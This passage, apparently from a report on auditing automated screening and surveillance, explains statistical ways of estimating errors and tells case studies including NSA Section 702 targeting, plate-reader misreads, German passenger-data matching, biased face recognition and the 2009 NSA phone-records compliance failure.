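Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If a tenth of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population.

The same reasoning can estimate how many errors remain in a set of files. Suppose two reviewers independently look for wrong flags in the same files. The first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 12 errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 40, or 30 percent. If she finds 30 percent of errors generally, then her 30 errors are 30 percent of the total, which must be about 100:

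total errors = first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds ÷ finds in common = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

Together the reviewers found 58 different errors (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves an estimated 42 that neither saw. The estimate is again uncertain because it depends on an overlap of only 12 errors. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 65 to 129 errors in total.

The calculation requires each error to be equally easy to find and the reviewers to work independently, and neither condition is likely to be quite true. Suppose a bad translation causes another 100 errors, and neither reviewer reads the original language. Their lists don't change, so the estimate remains 100, but the real total is 200. The estimate is also too low in less extreme cases, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors. This increases the overlap and makes the reviewers seem more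 thorough than they are.

The estimate will be too high if the reviewers specialise. If one looks mainly for mistaken identities and the other for outdated evidence, they might find only two errors in common, and the formula would give a total of 600. Reviewers who mistake correct decisions for errors also inflate the total, because two people rarely make the same mistake.

An agency can reduce these problems by choosing two reviewers with different training and information and giving them the same definition of an error. If the reviewers probably miss the same kinds of errors, the agency should treat the estimate as a minimum. It also has to keep each reviewer's list of errors, not just the totals, because the formula uses the number of errors both reviewers found.

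### The 0.4 percent error rate in US surveillance

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects the communications of foreigners abroad under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It may not target Americans anywhere, or anyone in the United States. An analyst chooses a "selector", such as an email address or phone number, and must determine that its user is a foreigner outside the country. Two senior analysts review the request before collection begins. A special court approves the general procedures but not individual selectors.

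In 2013 the Justice Department examined a year of data to find out how often the determinations about nationality and location were wrong. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, or PCLOB, published the result the following year. In 0.4 percent of targeting decisions, the selector had a user who was American or in the United States at the time.

This count could include a mistake only if the NSA noticed it after receiving the communications. Analysts had to look at a sample of what each selector produced. For email addresses, an automated system reminded them to do this within five business days of the first data and at least every 30 days after that, but there were no such reminders for telephone calls collected from the network's backbone. The agency also routinely checked every selector. Still, The Washington Post's *Oversight board says NSA data mining puts citizens’ privacy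 at risk* (2014) quotes PCLOB's finding that analysts "do not review all or even most communications" they acquire. An American living abroad who writes to local friends in the local language could easily escape notice.

The 0.4 percent is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of the true rate, which would be

true error rate = 0.4 percent ÷ share of wrong determinations that the NSA realised were wrong.

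The true error rate was just above 0.4 percent if the agency discovered nearly all of its mistakes, 0.8 percent if it discovered half, and 4 percent if it discovered a tenth. PCLOB's account does not include the share of mistakes the agency discovered. The Justice Department could have estimated it by drawing a random sample of selectors and investigating their users afresh, whether or not anyone had raised a doubt.

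The count also covers only mistakes about whether a target was a foreigner abroad. It reasonably leaves out foreigners who later travelled to the United States, since the original determination was right. But it also leaves out foreigners abroad who had no intelligence value. Analysts had to cite evidence for a target's location, but they typically wrote no more than one sentence on the intelligence purpose. PCLOB concluded that outside reviewers examined the purpose less rigorously than the location. If the NSA wrongly took a foreigner abroad for an arms dealer's associate, he could remain under surveillance without ever counting as an error.

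The emptywheel blog post *NSA Only Finds 59% of Its Targeting of US Persons* (2014) applies the 0.4 percent error rate to the 89,138 people targeted in 2013 and estimates that 356 Americans were wrongly targeted. An internal NSA audit listed at most 211 such cases for a period that may partly overlap, so the post concludes that the NSA's internal reviews miss some. That is plausible, but the calculation doesn't prove it, because the rate is a share of targeting decisions and one person may have several selectors. The rate also counts errors involving foreigners who were in the United States.

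The two totals are also not enough for capture-recapture, which requires knowing how many cases were on both lists. If all 211 were among the 356, the formula would give a total of 356. If only 105 were, it would give about 715. The Justice Department counted mistakes that the NSA had already noticed, so the lists were not independent and the estimate would probably be too low even if the overlap were known.

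The NSA's equipment sometimes collected a whole bundle of messages because one of them concerned a target. In 2011 the agency drew a statistical sample of the collected material for people to examine, and the surveillance court used it to estimate annual totals. About 7,000 to 8,000 bundles a year came from users who were in the United States and were not targets. For another 97,000 to 140,000, the agency could not tell where the user was. The number from people in the United States could therefore have been as low as 7,000 or as high as 148,000. A larger sample would hardly have narrowed that range, because the uncertainty came mostly from users the reviewers could not locate.

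More recent figures look better, but they measure compliance with procedures rather than the accuracy of determinations. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which its staff wrote and the board did not vote on, says the NSA complied with its targeting procedures at least 99.82 percent of the time between June 2021 and November 2024. The staff take this as evidence that agencies overwhelmingly do not target Americans, even by mistake. But the remaining 0.18 percent consists of breaches of procedure, including late notifications and documentation errors. It excludes cases in which an analyst followed every rule and reasonably but wrongly concluded that an American was a foreigner. The two figures therefore do not show that wrong determinations fell by half after 2013.

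The distinction matters more as the programme grows. The NSA targeted about 350,000 people in 2025, roughly four times as many as in 2013. If the old rate of 0.4 percent still applies, which it may not, about 1,400 of them were Americans or people in the United States.

### The burden on innocent people

Random checks harm people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. In the smuggling example, officers randomly searched 9,998 travellers who had no drugs in order to find two who did. They would have searched 9,800 innocent travellers anyway because the system wrongly flagged them, so measuring the system's sensitivity roughly doubled the number of innocent people searched. If each random search took half an hour, travellers would lose 5,000 hours in total, and the estimate of sensitivity would still range from 22 to 89 percent.

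The agency can run a survey of random searches for a limited period, or add a few random searches each day and combine a year's results. The US customs and immigration schemes were meant to inspect only slightly more travellers than would normally be inspected intensively. Random selection also spreads the burden evenly, whereas a bad scenario may send officers to the same kinds of people for years.

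Other methods are less intrusive, but each has a gap:

| Method | Burden on innocent people | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Searching randomly chosen travellers | A full search | Reliable rates for very rare threats |
| Recording the results of random searches that officers already make | Nothing extra | Much, if officers did not really choose at random |
| Reviewing the files of randomly chosen unflagged people | Some loss of privacy | Anything the files don't contain |
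| Comparing old decisions with later arrests and seizures | Longer storage of personal data | Offenders whom nobody ever caught |
| Seeded tests | Almost none | Threats that the testers did not imagine |
| Comparing two reviewers' lists of errors | Some loss of privacy | Blind spots that the reviewers share |

Recording the results of random searches that already take place is the easiest method to justify, because travellers bear the burden of these searches whether or not the agency learns from them.

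Corbin and colleagues propose another method for software that exempts people from a check. In their medical example, the software would withhold a random share of its warnings against ordering a test, say one in 20. Doctors would order those tests as usual, and each result would count 20 times in the estimate to represent the tests that nobody ordered. A border agency could do the same with a programme that lets low-risk travellers skip inspection, by inspecting a random one in 20 of them. Those travellers would lose a privilege for a day, which is easier to defend than searching people whom officers would otherwise have left alone. The method works poorly where a flag triggers the search. Withholding the flag would spare some innocent travellers, but it might also let a smuggler through, and the agency would never learn the outcome.

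Surveillance is harder to check in this way. To find out whether a randomly chosen email address belongs to an American, a reviewer may have to read more of that person's messages than the original analyst did. The target will not notice but still loses privacy, and some targets will be people whom the rules protect. To limit the intrusion, a separate team could do the review, look only for evidence of nationality and location, and report nothing else to the analysts. The Justice Department counted an error rate of 0.4 percent. At that rate, the team would find about 40 errors in a random sample of 10,000 selectors. If it found 80, the NSA would know that it had been overlooking about half of its mistakes.

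## How to tell systematic error from chance

If a random sample of 10,000 surveillance selectors contains 40 wrong determinations, the error rate is 0.4 percent whether the errors are unrelated or 30 of them come from one outdated list of foreign phone numbers. In the second case, repairing the list would also prevent most of next year's errors.

An error is systematic if it shares a cause with other errors, so that it recurs for a particular group, place, data source or software version. The usual causes are similar names, outdated records, faulty data from one airline, a lowered threshold, or a model that works worse for some groups of people. An agency that corrects wrong flags one at a time can handle hundreds of these errors without noticing that they share a cause.

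### Misread plates in Roseville

In Roseville, California, plate readers misread a 9 on one man's number plate as an 8 at least six times, each time flagging his car as stolen or linked to a felony, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026). The alerts continued after he removed a plate cover that officials thought might be responsible.

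City police reviewed 1,427 stolen-vehicle and felony alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that the software had misread the plate in 71 percent of them, or about 1,010. If these mistakes had fallen at random on 100,000 cars that all passed the cameras equally often, the chance that any one car would be misread six times would be less than one in a billion. Differences in how often cars pass the cameras can't explain six misreads of the same car, so something about this plate, or the camera that kept reading it, caused the error.

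Flock Safety, which makes the cameras, says they read more than 96 percent of characters correctly under optimal conditions. That is compatible with the police figure of 71 percent, which is a share of alerts, not of plates. At 96 percent per character, the chance of reading all seven characters of a plate correctly is 0.96⁷, or about 75 percent, if the errors are independent. If a million cars pass, 100 of them stolen, the cameras will read 75 of the stolen plates correctly and misread about 250,000 of the others. If one misreading in 1,000 matches a plate on the list, there will be 250 false alerts and 75 true ones, so 77 percent of the alerts will be misreadings.

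An average accuracy of 75 percent could mean that the cameras have a one in four chance of misreading any car, or that they always misread the same quarter of cars. Only the second, systematic kind of error produces six alerts for the same man.

Flock blames the misreadings on the installation. Roseville used older cameras, mounted them higher and farther away than the company recommends, and photographed only the rear of each car to avoid recording faces. The police could check Flock's explanation by counting misreadings per camera. If the cameras closest to the recommended position did just as badly, the explanation would be wrong.

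### Outdated lists in Los Angeles

The cameras had correctly read the plates behind the 161 wrong alerts that the Los Angeles audit counted in two months, so a better camera would not have prevented them. How long an outdated entry remains depends on the hot list, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General. A vehicle stays on California's list until somebody finds it and the police force that entered it removes it. The county sheriff's entries also have no automatic expiry date, but entries that city officers add by hand expire after three days.

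Sorting the 161 alerts by list and by the force that made each entry would show whether one office was slow to remove recovered cars. The audit does not include this breakdown. Giving every entry an expiry date would be a crude remedy, since a car can still be missing when its entry expires.

News reports presented the audit's findings as an error rate and attributed it to the wrong company. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gives a rate of 32.3 percent and attributes the errors to Flock's cameras. But the alerts came from in-car police cameras supplied by another company, Axon. CBS News' *LAPD pauses use of Flock license plate reading cameras* reports that the city paused Flock's contract over privacy and data ownership, and that the Axon contract stayed in force. The pause will therefore not remove the errors that the audit counted.

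The 32.3 percent is press arithmetic and does not appear in the audit. It divides the 161 cars that were not stolen by the 498 that were either not stolen or recovered. Other denominators give very different results:

| Denominator | Number | 161 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts from the in-car system | 50,180 | 0.3% |
| Different plates that raised an alert | 5,911 | 2.7% |
| Cars recorded as recovered or not stolen | 498 | 32.3% |

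The first two figures understate the error rate because they count every alert with an unknown outcome as correct. The third covers only alerts that somebody followed up and recorded, and nobody knows whether the others were similar. It may also miss some stolen cars. Officers can enter only one outcome per alert, so a stop that led to both an arrest and a recovered car might be recorded only as an arrest. Suspects in 49 of the arrests were charged with stealing or taking a vehicle. If none of the vehicles in those cases were among the 337 recoveries, the rate would fall to about 29 percent.

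The records also contain errors. When several patrol cars reach the same scene, each gets an alert and each crew may enter an outcome. The inspector general found 1,182 alerts where the recorded action did not match what had happened. The four main outcome counts add up to 6,255, more than the number of plates, so some of the counts must overlap.

CBS News also describes all 161 alerts as traffic stops. The audit says only that officers investigated and found that the cars were not stolen, and some of those cars may have been parked. The police commission voted to adopt the audit's recommendations, including a standard way of documenting stops that start with an alert. If officers must also record the cause of each wrong alert, the next audit could separate misread plates from outdated entries.

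### Coding errors by cause and version

Version 4.2 of a hypothetical risk model wrongly flagged the rebooked passenger whose record appeared earlier. On its own, her case would look like bad luck. Suppose the agency records a cause for every wrong flag it discovers, then compares two versions of the model that each raised 10,000 flags and were checked equally thoroughly.

| Cause of the wrong flag | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 |
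|---|---|---|
| Similar name | 20 | 21 |
| Outdated record | 14 | 15 |
| Airline changed the booking date | 2 | 30 |
| Other or unknown | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 78 |

The total has risen by about half, which is worrying, but the third row is more useful to an engineer because it isolates a specific mistake. If both versions were equally prone to this mistake, the 32 cases would divide between them like 32 coin tosses, and version 4.1 would get two or fewer about once in eight million times. The new version may be replacing the original booking date with the date of the latest change, which an engineer can test by running old files through both versions.

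If an analyst searches a table of 12 causes and 20 airports for patterns, about 12 of its 240 cells will pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance. The analyst should treat a suspicious cell as a hypothesis and check it on new cases. Expectations can also distort the coding. After a memo about rebooked passengers, staff will find more of them, so someone needs to recode a sample of the older errors under the same instructions, preferably without knowing which version raised each flag.

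### What a control chart can detect

Coding helps find the cause of a problem, but the agency may first need to notice it. Walter Shewhart developed the control chart in the 1920s to help factories distinguish ordinary variation from a real change in production. An agency can use the same chart for flags if it checks a random sample of them every week.

Suppose it checks 1,000 flags a week, and on average 5 percent have turned out to involve the wrong person. The weekly number will vary even if nothing changes. The usual limits are three standard deviations on either side of the average:

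limits = *p* ± 3 × √[*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*],

where *p* is the average error rate and *n* the number of flags checked. Here the limits are 2.9 and 7.1 percent, so any week with 30 to 70 errors is unremarkable. If 82 turn up in the week after an update, somebody should investigate the update.

The chart detects large changes faster than small ones. If the true rate rises to 8 percent, the first week's result has about an 87 percent chance of exceeding the upper limit. If it rises only to 6 percent, the chance is about 8 percent each week, so detection takes around 12 weeks on average. Analysts therefore add rules for runs, such as investigating after eight consecutive weeks above the average. A drop below the lower limit also deserves attention, because reviewers may have stopped looking.

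If an agency has no sample and plots the errors people report, its chart will show how often people report errors rather than how often errors occur. A campaign that encourages complaints would make the system appear to be failing. The chart also detects only change, so a system that has always confused people with similar names will stay within the chart's control limits.

### Germany's passenger-data matches

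Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office compares airline bookings with lists of wanted people and objects. By 31 March 2019 its software had produced 94,098 hits, and manual review upheld only 277 of them, rejecting 99.7 percent. The counts come from the Bundestag's *Nutzung von Fluggastdaten beim Zoll* (2019), in which the German parliament published the government's answers to opposition members. Wahl's *Collection of PNR Data Under Judicial Scrutiny in Germany* (2019) describes the 277 as cases in which police took follow-up measures, such as an arrest or a covert check. The two descriptions are not equivalent, because a match can be correct without leading to an arrest, as when a wanted person books a flight but never boards.

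When asked for every reason behind the rejections, the government gave essentially one, which was that most airlines did not collect or send birth dates or other details that would reliably identify a passenger. The government denied that different spellings or transcriptions of names caused the rejections, or that the matching software had any weakness.

The point about birth dates is plausible. A 60-year range of ages contains about 22,000 possible birth dates, so two people who share a name will rarely share one. But missing birth dates would not rule out a fault in the software's design, because somebody decided that it should raise a hit without one. The explanation is also easy to test by comparing hits with and without a birth date, but the government offered no such comparison. If reviewers rejected nearly all hits without a birth date and few of those with one, the government was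 right. If they rejected most of both, spelling or the matching rules could again be the cause.

Later figures look much better:

| Period | Automated flags | Upheld on review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To March 2019 | 94,098 hits | 277 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 441,608 hits | 87,845 | 20% |
| 2024 | 214,240 cases | 89,982 | 42% |
| 2025 | 247,042 cases | 100,406 | 41% |

A Bundestag paper quotes the 2022 figures. The 2024 figures come from the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025), and the 2025 figures from its *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

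Part of the improvement may come from a change in counting. One passenger on one flight can generate several hits, and the figures for 2024 and 2025 combine these into a single case. If false hits tend to occur several at a time, counting cases will make the share upheld look higher even if the software works as before.

The mix of alerts also affects the share that survives review. In 2025 the office passed on 76,204 alerts about wanted objects, about three quarters of everything it passed on if the government counts both in the same way. For passenger data, the objects are presumably mostly lost or stolen identity documents. Document numbers can be matched exactly, so these alerts should survive review far more often than matches on common names. Adding many of them would raise the overall share even if name matching had not improved. The government has no analysis of what happened after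 these alerts.

The published figures for people include only cases in which officers met the passenger and confirmed that this was the wanted person. There were 12,819 such cases in 2025, including 1,556 arrests. If the remaining 24,000 or so alerts concerned people, slightly more than half led to such a confirmation. The others could concern travellers who never boarded, travellers whom officers missed, or innocent people flagged because of their names, but the figures do not separate these groups.

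The software also flags travellers who fit a "pattern", a set of conditions like Canada's scenarios. These cases fell from 6,831 in 2024 to 4,615 in 2025, although the number of passengers rose by 15 percent. At the 2024 rate there would have been about 7,860, and chance would change that by a few hundred at most. Chance therefore doesn't explain the fall, but the totals don't show whether officials retired a bad pattern, narrowed a good one, or lost some data. Counts for each pattern would probably show which of these happened. In October 2025, 83 patterns were in use, the oldest for nearly four years and the newest for five days.

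### Why unequal hit rates don't prove bias

An appealing test for discrimination is to compare each group's hit rate, the share of searches that succeed. If officers find drugs less often on members of one group, they may be searching that group on weaker evidence. By this reasoning, which comes from the economist Gary Becker, an unbiased agency should have equal hit rates across groups.

Suppose an agency searches everyone whose risk of carrying drugs is above 10 percent, whichever group they belong to. In group A, 100 people have a risk of 15 percent and another 100 have a risk of 60 percent. In group B, all 200 people have a risk of 15 percent. Officers will find drugs on about 75 of the 200 people in group A (15 + 60), a hit rate of 37.5 percent, and on about 30 of the 200 in group B, a hit rate of 15 percent. By this test, group B's lower hit rate indicates that the agency treats that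 group more harshly, even though it applies the same rule to both.

The test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose the agency searches members of group B at any risk above 3 percent, and this time the group contains 100 people at 5 percent and 100 at 70 percent. Officers again find drugs on 75 of 200. The hit rates are now identical, but officers searched 100 people in group B at a level of risk that would not have led them to search anyone in group A.

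The hit rate is an average over everyone searched, but the fairness of the threshold depends on the people closest to it. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Because of it, the Canadian contraband figures, with hit rates of 3 percent for one departure country and 52 percent for another, are a good reason to investigate but don't prove that the agency applied different standards.

A better test compares people just above the threshold in each group. In the first example, officers would find drugs on about 15 percent of them in both groups. For this test, the agency needs enough cases and a record of each person's score and the threshold in force that day. With 100 such people in group A and 200 in group B, chance alone could easily produce a gap of eight percentage points.

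The scores need checking too. If people in group B with a score of 15 percent actually carry drugs 5 percent of the time, a single threshold treats them more harshly than it appears to. Analysts can check for this by comparing search results between groups at each score. But officers may have chosen whom to search for reasons other than the score, which brings back verification bias, so some of those searches should be random.

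If nobody stored a score, researchers can try to infer the threshold. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel did this in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2017) for 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. Their model used how often officers searched each group and how often they found contraband, and it suggested that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers. The method depends on assumptions about how risk varies within each group, which an agency with proper records would not have to make.

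### Demographic differences in British face recognition

Tests with known answers avoid the problem of unequal risk, because the testers know whether each person is in the database. Britain's National Physical Laboratory ran such a test for the Home Office on Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, the software that searches the Police National Database (NPL, 2025). The laboratory aimed to measure the software's accuracy and how evenly it performs across demographic groups. The relevant error is a false positive identification, in which the software suggests a candidate for someone who is not in the database.

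Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The article quotes the laboratory's conclusion that some groups were more likely to appear wrongly in results "in a limited set of circumstances". That wording is accurate but easy to read as reassurance. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the software misidentified Black and Asian people and women at significantly higher rates than white men. It also reports that police forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one.

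The forces were partly right. A stricter setting removes true candidates along with false ones, and a detective without a suspect may prefer a long list. But to justify the looser setting, the forces would have to show how many more offenders it identified and how many more innocent people it suggested, separately for each group, rather than combining them in a total of "potential suspects".

Group differences can grow or shrink with the threshold. A laboratory test published in 2023 covered live face recognition in London and South Wales. According to MCTD, a research centre in Cambridge, the London system had a very low false-positive rate and no statistically significant variation by race, age or gender at a threshold of 0.6 or above. A police force that sets the threshold below 0.6 can't rely on that result.

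A test can find "no significant variation" even when error rates differ widely between groups. If the true false-positive rates were 1 in 400 for one group and 1 in 10,000 for another, a test with 1,000 searches per group would still produce no false positives at all about 7 percent of the time. The difference would matter over thousands of searches.

The Home Office says it has procured a new algorithm that works without significant demographic variation at suitable settings. It has also published an independent report on an Idemia algorithm chosen for a new national face-matching service. The laboratory tested that algorithm with a similar but not identical method. The people searched are affected by the setting police actually use, so each decision record should include it.

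The Home Office notes that, as a safeguard, a trained user and an investigating officer must visually assess every possible match. This should stop many errors, but perhaps fewer than one would hope, because the software returns the faces that look most like the suspect, and people are also most likely to mistake those faces for the suspect's.

### How unrecorded errors become training data

Errors spread when an agency uses its own records to decide where to look next, whereas the errors discussed so far stayed where they occurred.

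Suppose 2 percent of passengers at each of two airport terminals are smuggling. Officers search 600 people at the first terminal and find 12 smugglers, and search 400 at the second and find 8. If the agency records only the smugglers it finds, the first terminal will appear to have 50 percent more of them. Software that divides the next year's 1,000 searches in proportion to those finds will again assign 600 to the first terminal, and the records will appear to confirm its prediction every year. If the software instead assigns all the searches to the first terminal, officers will find 20 smugglers there and none at the second.

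The missing data are the unsuccessful searches, or false positives. If the records included 588 of them for one terminal and 392 for the other, anyone could see that the rates were equal.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread across much of the city, while the police records clustered in a few mostly non-white and low-income neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on the records, they found that it would have sent patrols back to the same neighbourhoods. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar between the two groups. They then assumed that patrols would discover 20 percent more crime wherever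 the algorithm sent them, and its predictions became more concentrated over time.

This was a simulation, and a survey of drug use is an imperfect guide to the offences police want to find, such as dealing. The simulation is still good evidence that an algorithm trained on police records can learn where police have been.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained the mechanism mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). Their model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Every day someone draws a ball, sends a patrol to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. When one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime than the other, its share of the balls eventually approaches 100 percent, so a difference of a tenth in the crime rate can end with nearly all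 the patrols in one place. Crimes that residents report weaken the effect but don't remove it.

One remedy is to give a discovered crime less weight the more likely the system was to send a patrol to the place where it was found. If patrols visit one neighbourhood on 80 days and discover 88 crimes, and visit another on 20 days and discover 20, the raw counts differ by a factor of more than four, but the rates per visit are 1.1 and 1.0. An agency can make this correction only if it knows how many patrols it sent to each place, including those that found nothing.

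The same loop can form around one person. When Canada's border agency checks a flagged traveller with US authorities, the query could leave a record in a foreign database. If an officer finds that record a year later and mistakes it for independent intelligence, the officer will be treating a result of the original flag as evidence for it. The agency can prevent this by recording where each piece of information came from and by sending corrections to everyone who received the flag.

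## How outsiders can audit a secret system

If an agency mistakes a partner's record of the agency's own query for new intelligence, it will probably not notice, because each file looks complete to the officer reading it. Someone outside the unit might notice, but only with access to both files and some knowledge of how the systems connect. Possible reviewers range from the agency's own compliance staff to judges.

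| Auditor | Independence | Access | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal compliance staff | Weak, since they answer to the agency's managers | Usually the widest, every day | Can stop a practice if managers agree |
| Inspector general of a department | Stronger, with a separate duty to report | Broad, within one department | Recommends |
| Intelligence oversight body | Strong, if its members are secure in office | Broad, often across several agencies | Recommends and publishes |
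| Court | Strong | Mostly what the government files | Issues binding orders |
| Cleared researchers | Depends on who pays them and who controls publication | What the agency gives them | None |

These are tendencies, and titles can be misleading. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, for example, works outside the two agencies he inspects, so his office is closer to an oversight body than to the inspector general of a US department.

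Most auditors can only make recommendations, which an agency can refuse, as TSA did with one after the covert tests with fraudulent identification. A court can order an agency to stop, but it learns about the system mainly from the government's filings, so it needs someone else to check whether they are true.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor starts with an inventory of the systems, the data that flow between them and the rules for each. The auditor checks the agency's own list against purchase contracts, user accounts and data-sharing agreements, which may reveal tools that the list omits. If a tool is missing from the inventory, the auditor won't sample its results, and an otherwise accurate audit can miss its errors.

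The auditor, not the agency, must then draw a random sample of cases. If 2 percent of flags break a rule, a random sample of 150 will include at least one breach about 95 percent of the time. The sample could easily miss one careless analyst or one bad week, so the auditor should also take a few cases from every user. If the agency has deleted its cleared flags, the sample can include only flags that led to action.

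For each case, the auditor reconstructs what happened, from the arrival of the data to the action and its outcome, preferably using records from more than one source. If nobody recorded the reasons for a decision, the auditor has to ask the officer, who may not remember or may give a reason thought of later.

The auditor then reruns the system on the stored inputs, using the version that raised the flag. If the score differs from the original, somebody has changed the software or the data, or the process includes an unrecorded step. Changing one input at a time, such as the booking date, shows what the score depends on. If the agency keeps only its current version, the auditor may be testing software that no longer has the fault.

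Interviews are most useful after this work, when the auditor can ask about particular cases. Engineers, analysts and lawyers should explain separately how the data move and what the rules mean, because their disagreements may point to a fault that none of them has noticed. The auditor needs records to tell which of them is right.

Auditors should report how many cases they could not resolve. Suppose 90 of the 150 sampled flags followed the rules, 6 broke them, and 54 had too little documentation to tell. The breach rate in the sample is then between 4 and 40 percent. If the report mentions only the six breaches, an agency that keeps fewer records will look better.

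Auditors need a new sample when they follow up, because an agency may sincerely believe it has fixed a problem when it hasn't. If the first audit couldn't establish a breach rate, they will have nothing to compare the second audit's rate with.

### The US phone-records case of 2009

Internal lawyers, an inspector general and a court oversaw the NSA's phone-records programme, but a daily breach went unreported for more than two years. The programme began in May 2006, when the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the agency collect call records in bulk. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anybody said. According to the court's *Order* (2009), nearly all the records concerned people whom the FBI was not investigating, which would ordinarily have been reason enough to refuse permission.

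The court allowed the collection partly because the government promised strict limits on searching it. An analyst could start a search only from a phone number that the NSA had specific grounds to link to certain terrorist groups, a standard called "reasonable, articulable suspicion".

The agency also had an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared the list with the incoming call records and notified staff of any match. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935, or about 11 percent, had met the standard. Nobody had approved the other 15,900 for use with these records, so comparing them broke the rules even where suspicion was justified.

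The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) explains how this happened. The court's rule covered access to "archived data", and NSA staff took this to mean the database where analysts ran their searches. They believed the rule did not yet apply to incoming records. The agency's lawyers approved the procedure the day after the court's first order. The judge later wrote that this reading of the rule "strains credulity", because it would let the NSA avoid the rule by choosing where to store the data.

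In August 2006 an NSA lawyer drafted the first report to the court and wrongly wrote that every number on the list met the required standard. He asked colleagues to make sure that everything in the report was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the error, and every later report included a similar description. The inspector general assessed the programme's controls that September. Internal oversight concentrated on analysts' searches of the database rather than on the list.

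In December 2008 the NSA told the court that the alert list had contained 27,090 numbers in early November. That figure came from another table, which recorded the numbers approved for searches. Counting the entries on the alert list could have exposed the problem, because the total would not have matched the report.

The breach came to light after Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009, where staff described how the alert list worked. The lawyers emailed the same day to ask whether they had understood correctly. The NSA confirmed most of their understanding on 14 January, and the department notified the court the next day. The agency then tried to repair the software, loaded the wrong list by mistake, and shut down the alert process on 24 January.

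Further breaches soon emerged. A second automated tool had been searching the records from unapproved numbers since May 2006. The government had already reported that 31 analysts used 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers over five days in April 2008 without realising they were searching these records. The agency retrained them and changed the software to make analysts confirm their access. Two analysts then searched the records from another 280 unapproved numbers in about six weeks.

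The NSA's director acknowledged that "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of the system's architecture. The judge concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether the agency was following the rules. He wrote that this part of the programme had "never functioned effectively".

His order of 2 March 2009 let the NSA keep collecting the records but restricted how it could use them. Technical staff could access them to check the data and test repairs. To search them for intelligence purposes, the government needed the court's approval case by case. It could search first only if someone's life was in imminent danger, and then had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Before regular access could resume, the government had to report every violation it found, justify the programme's value, and swear that it had tested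 its technical repairs.

The Department of Justice responded for the government with its *Report of the United States* (2009), filed that August after a review of the whole system. Staff had approved a significant number of domestic phone numbers without the required legal review. Analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had been able to see search results that still contained Americans' identifying details. The NSA blamed the system's complexity, a lack of shared understanding among those responsible for it, and too narrow a focus on how analysts used the data.

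The court ended case-by-case approval in September 2009, according to a statement by the US intelligence director reposted on a blog as *dni clapper declassifies intelligence* (2013). But Homan and Kincaid (2014) note in their summary of the litigation that the NSA told the court about several more instances of mishandled data that same month. The court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013) confirms that it was still receiving reports every 30 days that year. A similar review of the NSA's internet-records programme found eleven concerns beyond the one the agency had already reported, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT*, and the judge in that case ordered the government to stop collecting.

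The harm done by the alert list is less clear. The NSA reviewed the 275 reports it had sent to other agencies and said none came from a search starting at an unapproved number. In one case, however, a supervisor approved a number only after it had set off an alert, and the resulting report gave the FBI 11 new numbers to look into. The unauthorised comparison therefore influenced whom the agency examined, even though the later search followed the rule.

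### Recent reviews in New Zealand and Canada

New Zealand's Inspector-General has reviewed how his country's intelligence agencies use AI while they are still at an early stage of adopting it. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) summarises his classified review of the domestic security service and the signals-intelligence agency. He found that both had approached AI cautiously and that neither relied on its outputs for decisions. They used it to speed up work such as triage, where software sorts large amounts of data for people to analyse.

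This is reassuring about automatic decisions, but triage also affects which messages people read. If the software ranks a crucial message low, an analyst may never read it, and then there will be no human decision for an auditor to review. The public summary gives no error rates for the tools.

Horsley also found that guidance was scattered across the agencies' document systems and that the documentation had some gaps, especially in how it described risks. The agencies told him that they were filling some of those gaps. He wants each tool to have a single, current source of information that is easy to find. An expert group within the agencies is responsible for creating a central list of systems, which would make the first step of any later audit much easier. Horsley is also discussing with the agencies how to build support for independent oversight into the technology before they use much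 more of it.

Canada's equivalent review, NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers national-security and intelligence activities. It has not yet produced public findings, and NSIRA still listed it as "In Progress" when the entry was last updated on 10 December 2025.

### The capacity of US oversight bodies

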